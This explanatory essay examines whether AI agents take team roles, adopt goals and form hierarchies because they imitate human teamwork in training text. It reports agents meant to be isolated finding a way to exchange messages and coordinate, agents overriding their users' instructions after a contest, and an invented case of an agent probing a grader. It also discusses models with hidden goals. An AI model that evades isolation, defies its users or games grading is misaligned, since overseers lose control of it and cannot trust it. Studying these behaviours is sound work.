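# Do AI agents take on team roles because they imitate human teamwork in their training text?

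## Role-taking, goal adoption and hierarchy among AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can work on a task over many steps instead of answering once. Developers often run many agents side by side, some as planned teams and others on separate tasks with no reason to know about one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate roughly 1,200 of its agents, which had separate tasks, but in July 2026 they found a way to exchange messages, named themselves, split up work and took assignments from a coordinator.

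One possible explanation for such behaviour is the imitation account. A language model learns mostly from human writing, much of it about people at work, and it may reenact what it has read when its own situation looks like a workplace. This account needs careful testing because it is easy to believe, and behaviour that resembles office life could have other causes. Testing it requires some knowledge of how a model becomes an agent, since several stages of that process could produce teamwork. It also requires definitions strict enough that an observer could sometimes conclude that an agent has not taken a role.

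### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers begin with pretraining. They collect text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) according to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, and adjust the model's parameters $\Theta$ so that it predicts each token better from the tokens before it. In symbols, training pushes up

$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta),$$

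where $u_i$ is the token to predict and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model can see. Nothing in this objective mentions teams. But a model predicts a meeting transcript or a thread of code-review comments better if it has picked up who tends to speak next and what they tend to ask for, so pretraining could teach it how people divide work. The product is a base model, which continues text and has no particular disposition to do what a user wants.

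Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, including examples of tool use. In preference tuning, they typically train a second model to predict human judgements of quality and use its scores as a reward. For mathematics and code, they can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

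Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could each produce teamwork even without examples of human teamwork in the training text. A message from another agent reaches a model as text in its context, much as a user's request does, so a model fine-tuned to respond to requests may respond to it too. Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that completes the task, which may include dividing the labour if several instances of a model train together.

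Some developers already train models directly for teamwork. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) lists five decisions that such training might shape: when to create a sub-agent, whom to give work to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Zhang found no explicit training method for the last of these as of May 2026. The clearest public case in the survey is Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained to direct other agents, up to 100 of them by the company's own figures. OpenAI and Anthropic document parallel agents in their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, but the public material that Zhang reviewed does not disclose whether either company trains its models specifically to coordinate. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that some of the best-known agents learned teamwork from such training rather than from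 pretraining.

Training can also produce a division of labour that is not much like an office's. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents learn to bid for the next move, and the highest bidder acts. In a crafting game where the group needs an iron pickaxe, an agent called Smith wins one turn with a bid of 0.8 and builds the crafting table. Control passes from agent to agent as the task changes, and no agent is in charge of the others.

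The last ingredient is the harness, the software around the model. Van Duijn and colleagues write, "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness builds the model's prompts, calls its tools, tracks state and runs the loop. It also supplies any channels to other agents and can impose a team structure outright. Less obviously, it can influence the model through what it leaves in the prompt, because models pick up patterns from examples in their context without any change to their parameters (in-context learning). An agent whose context holds hours of plans and status reports might therefore imitate its current colleagues, which is different from imitating the people in its pretraining text.

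### Taking a role, and who assigned it

In role-taking, an agent settles into a distinct, stable function in a group. Researchers can observe this by labeling everything the agent does by function, such as planning, writing code, checking or relaying news. The function is distinct if the agent's mix of labels differs from its teammates' by more than their different tasks would explain. It is stable if the mix in the first half of a run predicts the mix in the second half.

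Stability is the hardest part of the definition above to meet. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents move in and out of a bar and talk to whoever is near. One agent produced three types of message at different steps, which the paper interprets as adaptation to the situation rather than a fixed role. The paper also reports that social roles emerged spontaneously among the agents, including an altruistic supporter of others. By the definition above, the supporter has taken a role only if it keeps supporting others.

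*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) goes further, arguing that a role, for a language model, is "a computational function activated by task context", which the agent can drop without any loss. If that were true everywhere, there would be little role-taking to explain, because the "reviewer" would be whichever agent had just received some code. But an agent that could switch roles freely may still keep the one it has. Whether it switches is an empirical question, and may depend on how long the run lasts and how much of the agent's own past work remains in its context.

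A role can reach an agent in several ways, and they differ a lot in what they can show.

- The prompt assigns it. In MetaGPT, a framework that van Duijn and colleagues describe, developers tell the agents that they are the product manager, the architect, the engineer or the tester of a software company.
- Another agent assigns it. *SwarmBench* (2026) studies systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, creates helpers during the run and writes each one a role description, along with its choice of model, tools and subtask.
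- Nobody assigns it. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents an identical prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 software projects and a forum to coordinate on, and the agents came to specialise in particular types of discovery.

When an agent plays the tester because its prompt says so, this shows that it can follow the instruction and has learned what testers do. That is consistent with the imitation account but hardly tests it. If an orchestrator wrote the role description, the open questions are why it created a tester role and whether its own developers trained it to do so. Roles that nobody assigned are the most informative. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) studies these, contrasting groups under minimal prompting with frameworks that prescribe roles in detail.

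Even in open-ended simulations, van Duijn and colleagues warn of a "thin line between emergence and retrieval". Agents that converge on a norm may have built it through their interaction or recalled it from pretraining. That ambiguity is a nuisance for most simulation research, but here it is the point in dispute, because according to the imitation account, a large part of what looks like emergence is retrieval.

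### Following an instruction and adopting a goal

If agent A asks agent B to run a test, and B runs it and sends back the result, B has only followed an instruction. Goal adoption means that B pursues an aim that came from another agent or the group and that goes beyond its assigned task.

The notion is older than today's language models. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* treats the delegation and adoption of goals as basic ingredients of exchange, cooperation and organisation, and distinguishes levels of adoption. In the stronger forms of delegation, writes Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, one agent assigns part of its plan to another and the other accepts. With a language model the acceptance is hard to see. "Understood, I'll take this on" is cheap text, and a model may produce it whatever it does next. So the evidence has to come from conduct,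 and three marks seem usable:

1. The aim persists after the instruction has ended.
2. The agent pursues the aim at a cost to its own task.
3. The aim carries over to situations that the instruction did not cover.

Persistence needs the most care because it is easy to produce. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence, including a retained conversation, a task that can pause and resume, memory across encounters, and credentials that outlast the interaction that granted them. An agent that keeps probing a server because a scheduler restarts it every hour has a persistent task, but not necessarily a persistent aim.

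In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a model writing short programs of two to four subtasks. They found a sparse set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, whose output encodes the next subtask before the model starts it and remains recognisable while the model carries it out. A model of this type cannot carry such a state forward over a long stretch of text, so they propose that it re-reads the goal from the prompt, compares it with the progress so far, and pursues what is left. They could redirect the model to a different subtask partway through one by changing what these heads read from the task description.

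Short coding exercises are very different from a day of teamwork. But if agents generally work this way, a colleague's request that remains in the context can influence the agent again at each step, long after the job is done. A stricter test of persistence would explicitly withdraw the request or clear it from the context, then check whether the agent still pursues the aim. An agent that had already written the aim into its own notes would pass, which is reasonable because it acted to preserve the aim.

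Helping another agent is evidence of adopting its goal only if the helper gives up something to do it. An agent that already regards its own task as impossible gives up nothing by helping another. Even a real sacrifice doesn't always mean that the agent has adopted the other's goal. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents were told to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, they held a performance contest, and the losers let the winner's version stand, against their own users' instructions. The losers may have adopted the winner's goal or only stopped pursuing their own. To tell which, one would have to watch whether they then worked on the winning version without being asked.

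The closest laboratory analogue to carry-over is what Sen Sharma and colleagues call plasticity. They took the encoding of a subtask from a Python program and inserted it while the model was writing C++. The model then wrote different code for the same operation, with a mean success rate of about 87 percent. Carry-over between agents is a larger step. For example, an agent that has adopted the goal "keep the shared server running" should react to a threat that nobody mentioned when they asked for its help.

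An agent can also pursue an aim that came from neither the prompt nor another agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put an agent in a grid world that contained a key but no door. The useless key still influenced what the agent did and slightly lowered its performance. The paper conjectures that the agent had absorbed an association between keys and progress in games. This is not goal adoption, since nobody passed the aim on. If the conjecture holds, though, it suggests how associations from training might compete with a prompt, which is roughly what the imitation account requires.

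### Hierarchy

Hierarchy is a lasting asymmetry in which some agents give assignments and others carry them out. Researchers can measure it from the message log by counting, for each pair of agents, how many assignments each gave that the other carried out, leaving out orders that were ignored. A hierarchy exists where one agent's count stays well above the other's over successive stretches of the run, so a single favour is not enough.

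Castelfranchi distinguishes plain delegation from institutional delegation, in which the delegating party also empowers the other and hands over resources and some responsibility or duty. Agents can delegate in the plain sense without any of these institutional features. In the systems that *SwarmBench* studies, the design puts a single orchestrator in charge, so the log will show asymmetric delegation whatever the models learned from human text. Only an asymmetry that the harness did not create can be evidence for or against imitation.

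### The reviewer who starts giving orders

Suppose a developer tells an agent "you are the reviewer", and an hour later the agent is telling others what to build.

One order does not make it a coordinator. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, call such a turn role drift: the agent breaches the contract that says which functions its role may perform. They score each message with an energy,

$$E = \alpha D^{\text{out}} + \beta D^{\text{leak}} + \gamma D^{\text{ling}} + \delta D^{\text{logic}}.$$

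The four terms measure how far the message strays from the agent's own role, how far it moves into other agents' roles, whether it contains a type of utterance that the role forbids, such as delegating, and whether it breaks explicit rules. The Greek letters are weights. In a pilot sample, turns that the researchers had labelled as drifted scored 1.47 on average, and stable turns scored 0.36.

Departure from one's own role and entry into others' roles correlated at 0.76, which Maliha and colleagues take as a sign that agents drift towards a colleague's function and not just away from their own. Some of that correlation may come from the measure itself, which pools all the other roles into one space. When there are many other roles, a message that falls outside its agent's own role is likely to fall within that space.

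If this agent keeps giving orders and becomes the only one on the team that assigns work, it has taken the role of coordinator without being assigned it. There is also a hierarchy if the other agents comply, as they sometimes do. *CAMEL* (2023), an early framework that paired an instructing "user" agent with an "assistant" agent, reports cases in which the assistant suddenly began giving the instructions and the user followed them. None of this shows goal adoption, because the reviewer may be assigning work only so that it has something to review.

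The example is also hard because human reviewers do give orders, such as to fix a function, add a test and send the code back. An agent that imitated them faithfully would violate a developer's prompt that forbids delegation, but it would stay within the human role. An agent that began to assign new features would be outside both. Whether an agent is "out of role" therefore depends on whether it is judged against the developer's prompt or the human job, and the imitation account makes predictions about the human job.

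An agent's slip into a role with more authority is not, by itself, evidence that it is imitating office text either. In *SPASM* (2026), an agent playing a client who wants advice asks on the third turn, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", which is something the adviser would ask. The paper offers three complementary explanations: the labels for the two speakers have meanings for the model that affect its behavior, assistant training has given it certain habits, and each slip in the conversation makes another more likely. Only the first explanation leaves an obvious way for pretraining to contribute.

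### When resemblance would count as explanation

If agents behave this way because they imitate human text, they must have learned more from it than how organisations work, since an agent can know what a manager does without ever managing anyone. Anthropic's researchers conclude from their experiments that models have inherited the content of human institutions without necessarily inheriting the disposition that those institutions produced in people.

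If AI agents take on team roles because they imitate human teamwork, base models should already show the tendency before any post-training. Changing the pretraining text about human teamwork should change how agents work together, and workplace cues should prompt role-taking even when the task stays the same. Agents should also sometimes copy human arrangements that don't help them. People specialise partly because learning a second trade is slow, and they meet before acting partly because acting takes a lot of effort. Anthropic points out that passing on context can take an agent about as much work as acting on it, and that anyone can copy or repurpose an agent at will. A division of labour that resembles a human office even though it slows agents down would be much harder to explain without imitation than one that saves them time, which could have come from reinforcement learning as easily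 as from human text.

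## How predicting human text could produce a team member

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. The proposed explanation for how this could lead an agent to act, or to wait for a colleague to finish, is that the model learns to infer things about the text's author. Someone guessing the next line of an email does better if they know who is writing it and what that person wants. A model that has learned to work this out can also write the line itself, and when a harness executes what the model writes, the line can be an action. Researchers developed this idea for single characters, but the imitation account needs it to work for several characters who share a job.

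### Predicting an author, playing a character

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements (A), a third believed a different set (B), and the rest believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten statements from a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network to predict these articles. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, the network learned to infer each author's type, which helped it predict the rest of the article. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state partway through an article with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89 percent of the time.

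He claims that real language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and of other people who appear in it. He also claims that these representations influence what the model writes, in the way that a person's intentions influence what they say. In one experiment he cites, a network that had learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews had a single neuron that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The researchers could control whether the network wrote praise or complaints by fixing that neuron at its highest or lowest value.

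The causal link matters a lot for the imitation account because that account needs models to act on what they know about organisations. For a text predictor, working out what a manager would write next is nearly the same operation as writing it. Andreas describes his examples as narrow slices of belief and desire, and doesn't claim that models are humanlike in general. A model can represent whether a reviewer liked a pair of trousers much more easily than what a project lead wants done by Friday and why.

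A model that can write as an author is also distinct from that author. Andreas's network could write as an A-type or a B-type author without being either. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the difference with two terms that had spread online in 2022. The simulator is the base model together with the procedure that samples text from it and the interface around it. The simulacra are the characters that appear when the simulator runs. A character may behave as though it wants a promotion, but the simulator has no goals, just as the laws of physics govern people's movements without having goals. One simulator can run several characters with opposing aims in the same scene.

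Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how loosely a simulator holds a character. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one at the start, but a language model need not have picked anything. It gives answers that fit its previous answers, so the set of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then has the model generate that reply again, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They argue that characters work the same way. The model starts with a broad distribution over characters and each new piece of text narrows it, so the model is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied the part.

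This could explain how a reviewer drifts into giving orders. The developer's description of the role is short, and as the conversation grows, later text can extend or overwrite it. This also suggests that an agent might stop drifting by writing down its role. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model playing twenty questions could commit to an object by writing it in a hidden monologue, and an agent that writes "I am the reviewer" in its notes commits to its role in much the same way.

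A model that gets better at predicting office email also gets better at reproducing the missed deadlines and pointless meetings in it, because prediction doesn't favour characters who are good at their jobs. So if agents imitate human teams, they won't necessarily imitate the efficient ones.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models. The agents in today's teams have gone through post-training, and the imitation account needs the characters to survive it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that they do. Their theory consists of two claims:

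1. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one particular persona, the Assistant, and people who use an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that persona.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short statement of the theory, says that refinements to the Assistant take place "roughly within the space of existing personas". When developers reward an answer, they make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. If they reward clear status reports and asking before deleting files, they may also get some of a conscientious employee's other habits, including ones they never thought about. The Assistant could defer to a project lead without having been trained to, if the kind of person it resembles usually does.

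### Whether anything stands behind the persona

If an Assistant starts coordinating other agents, it matters whether the Assistant or something else in the trained model is pursuing the project's success. Marks and colleagues call this the question of where the agency is. By agency they mean, roughly, preferring certain outcomes, predicting what one's actions would lead to, and acting to bring about the preferred outcomes. They describe a range of views without choosing one.

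On the operating system view, the trained model is still a simulation engine with no aims of its own, perhaps with small additions such as an output filter. All the agency belongs to the persona. The agent coordinates because a person like the Assistant would do so in that situation, so this view fits the imitation account best. Shanahan and colleagues took a similar position when they wrote of dialogue agents that "it is role-play all the way down".

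On the router view, post-training adds a fairly simple mechanism, the router, that chooses which persona the model enacts. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers have trained to keep users engaged. It could learn to change persona when the current one isn't holding the user's attention, and would then pursue engagement even if none of the personas cared about it. By extension, if training rewards finished projects, a router might switch to a managerial persona whenever a team's work stalls. Each message would look like a human manager's because the persona came from human text, but the switch itself would come from reinforcement learning, so imitation wouldn't explain why the model took on the role.

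The most extreme view is the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that cartoons about AI depict in a friendly mask. In this view, the underlying model has its own goals, possibly very alien ones, and plays the Assistant to pursue them. It would coordinate other agents when that served its goals and could otherwise drop the role. Outside the chat format, trained models mostly continue text as base models do and show no sign of coherent goals, which Marks and colleagues count as evidence against strong versions of this view.

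There could also be humanlike layers between the model and the Assistant. One might be another persona, an actor who plays the Assistant either faithfully or with an agenda. Or the model might simulate a whole story in which the Assistant is only one character, and the plot might include events the Assistant never planned, such as its own gradual corruption. Narrative could matter more in a group than for a single assistant, because agents that read the same message board are all continuing the same story. If the thread starts to read like a heist story, several agents might play along even though none of them had planned a heist.

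Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete explanation. The imitation account can be right even if the explanation is somewhat incomplete, as long as the persona supplies the pattern of team conduct. That could be true under the operating system, faithful actor and narrative views, and partly true under the router view. If the shoggoth view is right, the imitation account describes only the persona the model presents, not what lies behind it.

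### The sum over scenes and roles

Put as a formula, the idea is that a model's next action depends on what scene it might be in and what role it might have there:

$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_{s,r} P(a \mid s, r, c)\,P(s, r \mid c), \qquad P(s, r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid s, r)\,P(s, r).$$

Here $c$ is the context (everything the model can currently read), $a$ is the next action, and the sum runs over possible scenes $s$ and roles $r$. $P(s,r)$ is how probable a scene and role are before the model reads the context, and $P(c \mid s,r)$ is how likely that scene and role are to produce the context. A scene that fits the context well gets more weight, which makes the actions typical of it more likely.

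Andreas's encyclopedia is a very small example of this, with three kinds of author instead of scenes and roles. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar view of pretrained models, in which a model implicitly maintains a distribution over hypotheses about a text's hidden context, such as what sort of author wrote it.

Any probability can be split up in this way, so the formula alone has almost no empirical content. The empirical claims are that the model's processing behaves roughly like this sum, and that people have written about the scenes and roles in it. The formula can describe the model's behaviour well whether or not the sum exists explicitly inside the network, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its characters.

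### From one character to a team

An ordinary chatbot always plays the Assistant in a conversation with a user. To act as part of a team, a model must also have learned how different people's roles fit together.

The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed a theory of this kind of knowledge in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977). They defined a script as a standard sequence of actions for a familiar situation, with slots for roles and objects, conditions for starting, and expected results. Their best-known example is a restaurant, where the roles include the customer, the waiter and the cook. If a story mentions that John ordered lobster, paid and left, readers assume that he ate it, because the script supplies the missing step. They wrote each script from the point of view of one role, because a customer and a cook see the same restaurant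 very differently.

Schank and Abelson wanted to give computers scripts, meaning the usual sequences of events in familiar situations, so that programs could understand stories. In the imitation account, a language model learns scripts without being given them, because they help it predict text. A workplace script for a software fault might go like this: someone reports the fault, a lead names an owner, everyone else leaves the code alone, the owner posts a fix, a reviewer comments, and the owner merges it. A model that knows this sequence can predict much of an issue thread from the first few messages.

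In sociological role theory, a role is a set of expectations that comes with a social position, whoever holds it. The same person behaves differently as a teacher than as a parent. People also press each other to keep to their roles. If someone ran last week's meeting, their colleagues will look to them to run this week's, and privately deciding to stop being in charge may not be enough to change that.

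The persona selection model describes one Assistant persona, which alone makes it hard to explain why one agent leads and another reviews when every agent on a team is a copy of the same model. Role theory helps with this gap by separating the person from the position. The copies could all be the same sort of character and still behave differently because they occupy different positions, as two similar people would if only one of them got the manager's job. The difference between positions can start with something very small, such as one agent happening to post first, having its name mentioned by another agent, or drawing a different word when the software samples from the model's distribution.

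Colleagues' expectations can also shape an agent's role, because they reach the agent as text in its context. If five messages treat Agent 12 as the lead, Agent 12 has read five pieces of evidence that it is the lead. An agent that developers have tested only by itself may therefore behave differently in a group, because the test did not include the messages that help fix its role.

Together, scripts and roles give a step-by-step sequence. In an invented example, Agent 3 posts on a shared board that it owns the login module and that the others should hold their changes.

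1. Agent 7 reads the message, which is a cue.
2. Its model gives more weight to scenes in which people write such messages, above all a team at work.
3. That scene has slots. Agent 3 fits the owner's, and Agent 7 fits the slot of a colleague who was about to edit the same code.
4. The slot comes with a goal, which is to avoid breaking the owner's work. Agent 7's user never mentioned this goal.
5. Agent 7 acts on the goal by replying that it will wait, and works on the tests in the meantime.

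When Agent 9 arrives, Agent 7's reply is already on the board. Agent 9 sees one agent claiming ownership and another complying, which fits a work team even better than the original message did. Each action becomes a cue for the next agent, so an accidental first move can end in a stable arrangement. The loop can also fail. If Agent 7 had ignored the request and edited the module, Agent 9 would have read an exchange in which claims of ownership have little effect.

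All three behaviours can arise in this sequence. Role-taking occurs when an agent keeps returning to the same slot in the script. Goal adoption can occur because slots come with goals, and an agent that accepts a slot may pursue an aim its own prompt never contained. Hierarchy occurs when the script has one slot for the person who assigns work and another for those who do it, and the same agents stay in those slots.

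### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and only show how the sum behaves. Before Agent 7 reads the board, its model has to allow for the possibility that the agent is taking an exam alone, working in a team or looking at a public forum. Messages that name an owner and ask others to hold off are very rare in exams, common in teams and occasional on forums.

| Scene | Probability before the message | Chance of such a message | Product | Probability after the message | Chance of waiting in this scene |
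|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo exam | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Work team | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Public forum | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.072, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. The team scene rises from 0.20 to about 0.83. To get the overall chance that Agent 7 waits, multiply each scene's probability by the chance of waiting in it and add the results. Before the message, this is

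$$0.70 \times 0.1 + 0.20 \times 0.9 + 0.10 \times 0.3 = 0.28,$$

and afterwards it is

$$0.097 \times 0.1 + 0.833 \times 0.9 + 0.069 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78.$$

Agent 7 is now far more likely to wait, although its task has not changed and nobody with authority over it has told it to wait. The example assumes throughout that Agent 7 is a colleague who is not the owner. A message naming Agent 7 as the owner might have raised the probability of the team scene just as much, but Agent 7 would have started work.

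The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Suppose the prompt makes it very clear that this is an individual exam, so that the three scenes start at 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. The same message then raises the team scene only to about 0.37, and the chance of waiting from 0.12 to 0.40. This is still a large change for one message from a stranger, but a developer who wants agents to ignore each other can evidently weaken this effect through the prompt.

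With the original numbers, a second message of the same kind would raise the probability of the team scene to about 0.98 if it were independent evidence, but on a board full of copies it often isn't. If Agent 9 writes in team style only because it has read Agent 3's message, its own message gives Agent 7 little new evidence. A model that counts that message at full value will overestimate the probability that it is on a team. In a group of such models, each new message could reinforce the error until the group treats itself as an organisation.

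The sum would be the same wherever the 0.9 came from. A model could have learned from thousands of issue threads that people wait when a colleague claims a file, or it could have learned to wait in multi-agent training because collisions reduced its reward. The further claim that the numbers come from human text makes this an imitation account.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the imitation account needs all of the following:

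1. The pretraining corpus contains workplace scripts.
2. Models learn these scripts in pretraining.
3. The situations in which agents work cue the scripts.
4. Post-training leaves the scripts in force.
5. The scripts, and not something else, drive the agents' role-taking, goal adoption and hierarchy.

Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument a probability of only about 33 percent.

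The training text describes offices, but perhaps not in the way premise 1 requires. Most conversation at work is private, and writers leave out whatever every reader already knows, which is what a script contains. Novels and management books also distort ordinary working days. But public software projects leave detailed records of who reported a fault, who took it on and who objected to the fix, and programming is a large part of what agents do. If the scripts come from these records, agents should resemble open-source contributors and maintainers more than corporate staff, and researchers who look only for chief executives and departments may miss the resemblance.

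A more specific gap in the corpus is the "ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself", which Marks and colleagues say doesn't appear frequently in fiction. They give this as a reason to add new kinds of AI character to the training text, but it is also a problem for the imitation account, since many agent teams consist of copies. The account could reply that an agent will follow the closest example it has and treat its copies as colleagues. The agent might then ask a copy for a second opinion and take its agreement as independent confirmation, or explain at length what the copy could work out for itself. If agents instead coordinate in ways that suit copies and have no human precedent, their behavior needs another explanation.

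The worry about premise 2 is that a model may know that review comes after a fix but be unable to hold a role through hours of work. Andreas notes that a person's full set of beliefs, desires and intentions is too large for the models of 2022, which could read only a few thousand tokens at once. Much longer contexts have since eased that limit, and a script is much smaller than that full set. To stay in role, an agent needs to know its place in the script and what usually comes next. It can often find both by re-reading the thread, much as the coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied seemed to re-read its current goal. This makes the premise quite plausible for exchanges that leave a written record, but less convincing for aims that should persist after the record is gone.

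Premise 3 depends on whether an agent's situation looks like a workplace to the model. Much of what an agent reads is file listings, error messages and program output, which a model can easily take for some other kind of document. For example, one of Anthropic's trained models, given a bare request for a poem, continued it as part of a notebook file's metadata. But harnesses also contain many workplace cues, some of them deliberate, including names, tickets, message channels and deadlines. Experimenters can test how strongly these cues work by varying them, so the premise doesn't have to rest on anyone's impression of what looks like an office.

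The cues might also lead the model to imitate AI characters rather than human ones. A trained model has learned that the Assistant is an AI, and Marks and colleagues expect it to draw on both kinds of character in the corpus. Material about earlier chatbots already seems to influence newer ones. Recent text also includes documentation for multi-agent systems, which describes roles such as planner, coder and critic. An agent that imitates this documentation picks up human teamwork only indirectly, through developers' ideas of what an AI team should look like. This weakens the imitation account without refuting it. It also makes the account harder to test, because removing stories about human offices from the corpus would leave the documentation in place.

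Premise 4 has the clearest argument in its favour. On one view of fine-tuning, training a model to answer $y$ to an input $x$ only changes the weights of scenes and roles it already knows:

$$P_{\text{new}}(s,r) \propto P_{\text{old}}(s,r)\,P(y \mid x, s, r).$$

Scripts would then survive unless training specifically made them improbable. Marks and colleagues think this is somewhat too strong, because post-trained models behave in some ways that a pure predictor would not. They still expect personas to persist, partly because post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. The other reason is that reusing an existing ability to simulate people is easier than building a new kind of agency, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

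Those reasons are weakest where agents get the most training. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed play in chess or Go from a randomly initialised network without using any human games, so agency does not require human examples. Marks and colleagues, like Anthropic, say that longer post-training might make models less persona-like. Marks and colleagues had no sense that the theory became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. The argument from reuse also depends on developers training for behaviour that a helpful person might show in conversation. It applies less well to multi-agent training, where the reward may depend on whether a hundred instances finish a job, a situation no helpful person has ever been in.

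Premise 5 is the most doubtful. Even if agents know workplace scripts, recognise a workplace and still have the scripts after post-training, they might divide labour because it works, because training rewarded it or because the harness was set up that way. The account may also fit any outcome, since the corpus contains both cooperative and mutinous teams, and someone can find a human precedent for almost any conduct after the fact. Marks and colleagues make the account more flexible still by attributing certain unhumanlike mistakes to a model simulating a person without the ability to do it well. They may be right, but if humanlike behaviour supports the theory and unhumanlike behaviour is treated as failed simulation, neither can count against it.

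Before looking at the agents, a researcher should write down the script's slots, the order of its steps and the cues expected to trigger it, so that it would be clear if the agents failed to follow it. The explanation may differ between the three behaviours. For example, an agent could take a reviewer's role because the thread reads like a code review, but obey a coordinator because training rewarded it for following instructions.

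## Other explanations of role-taking and what each predicts

There are at least four explanations other than imitation. Agents might divide work because they can see that it helps, because developers rewarded them as a group, because training as helpers taught them to obey messages, or because the prompt or harness set up the roles.

### Roles and leaders as a saving

A group of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. With 1,200 agents, about as many as in the July 2026 incident, that makes

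$$\frac{1200 \times 1199}{2} = 719{,}400$$

pairs that might need to keep each other informed. In a tree of command, every agent except the one at the top reports to exactly one other, so 1,199 links connect the whole group.

Like a tree, a shared message board avoids linking every pair of agents. It connects 1,200 agents with 1,200 links, one for each agent, and needs no leader. But if every agent posts once and reads everyone else's post, that makes 1,438,800 readings. In a tree where coordinators summarise, one report goes up each link and one assignment comes down, which makes about 2,400 messages. Reading uses up a language model's context, so a large group on a message board would benefit from an agent that sorts the posts. It would also benefit from middle managers, because a single coordinator who received 200 words from each of the others would have about 240,000 words to read.

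Some simulations support the idea that a penalty on links favours hierarchy. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) evolved artificial networks in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*. When connections were penalised, the networks became hierarchical and performed better. Without the penalty, they did not become hierarchical even if the task had a hierarchical structure. *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), a review, describes related models, including one in which maintaining a connection with another group member takes effort. But hierarchy in the work of Mengistu and colleagues means modules built out of smaller modules. No part of these networks gives or follows orders, so they are only an analogy for a team with a coordinator.

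Dividing work can improve language models' results too. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), Anthropic's research product, which runs several instances of its model Claude, beat a single instance by 90.2 percent on the company's internal test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens. Some of the gain therefore probably came from doing more work rather than from organising it well.

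The fact that a hierarchy would save 700,000 links doesn't explain how the agents came to have one. Training may have favoured groups that had one, or the agents may have copied it from people, who discovered the benefit long ago. Usefulness is a separate explanation only if the agents work out for themselves, from the task, that dividing the labour would help. In that case they should also stop dividing it when it no longer helps.

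### Shared reward and the agent that gives up its score

Multi-agent training could reward an agent for failing at its own task. Take an invented case in which five agents each have a problem to solve, and each succeeds with probability 0.1. One of them could give up on its own problem and spend its only attempt on finding out how the grader works. Suppose that what it learns raises the other four agents' chances to 0.4. The expected number of successes changes from

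$$5 \times 0.1 = 0.5 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0 + 4 \times 0.4 = 1.6.$$

If developers reward each agent only for its own success, giving up its chance lowers the agent's expected reward from 0.1 to 0, so training discourages the sacrifice. If they give every agent the group's total, the sacrifice raises the same agent's expected reward from 0.5 to 1.6. The chance that the whole group fails also drops, from $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ to $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$.

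The training program doesn't need any of these numbers. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026), a team attempts the same task several times and a program scores each attempt by the team's total. Training then makes the choices from above-average attempts more likely, whichever agent made them. Attempts that include the sacrifice tend to score above average, so the sacrifice becomes more common even though nobody marked it as good.

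The reward doesn't have to be fully shared either. OpenAI used a sliding scale to train agents for the video game Dota 2, which *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives as

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}.$$

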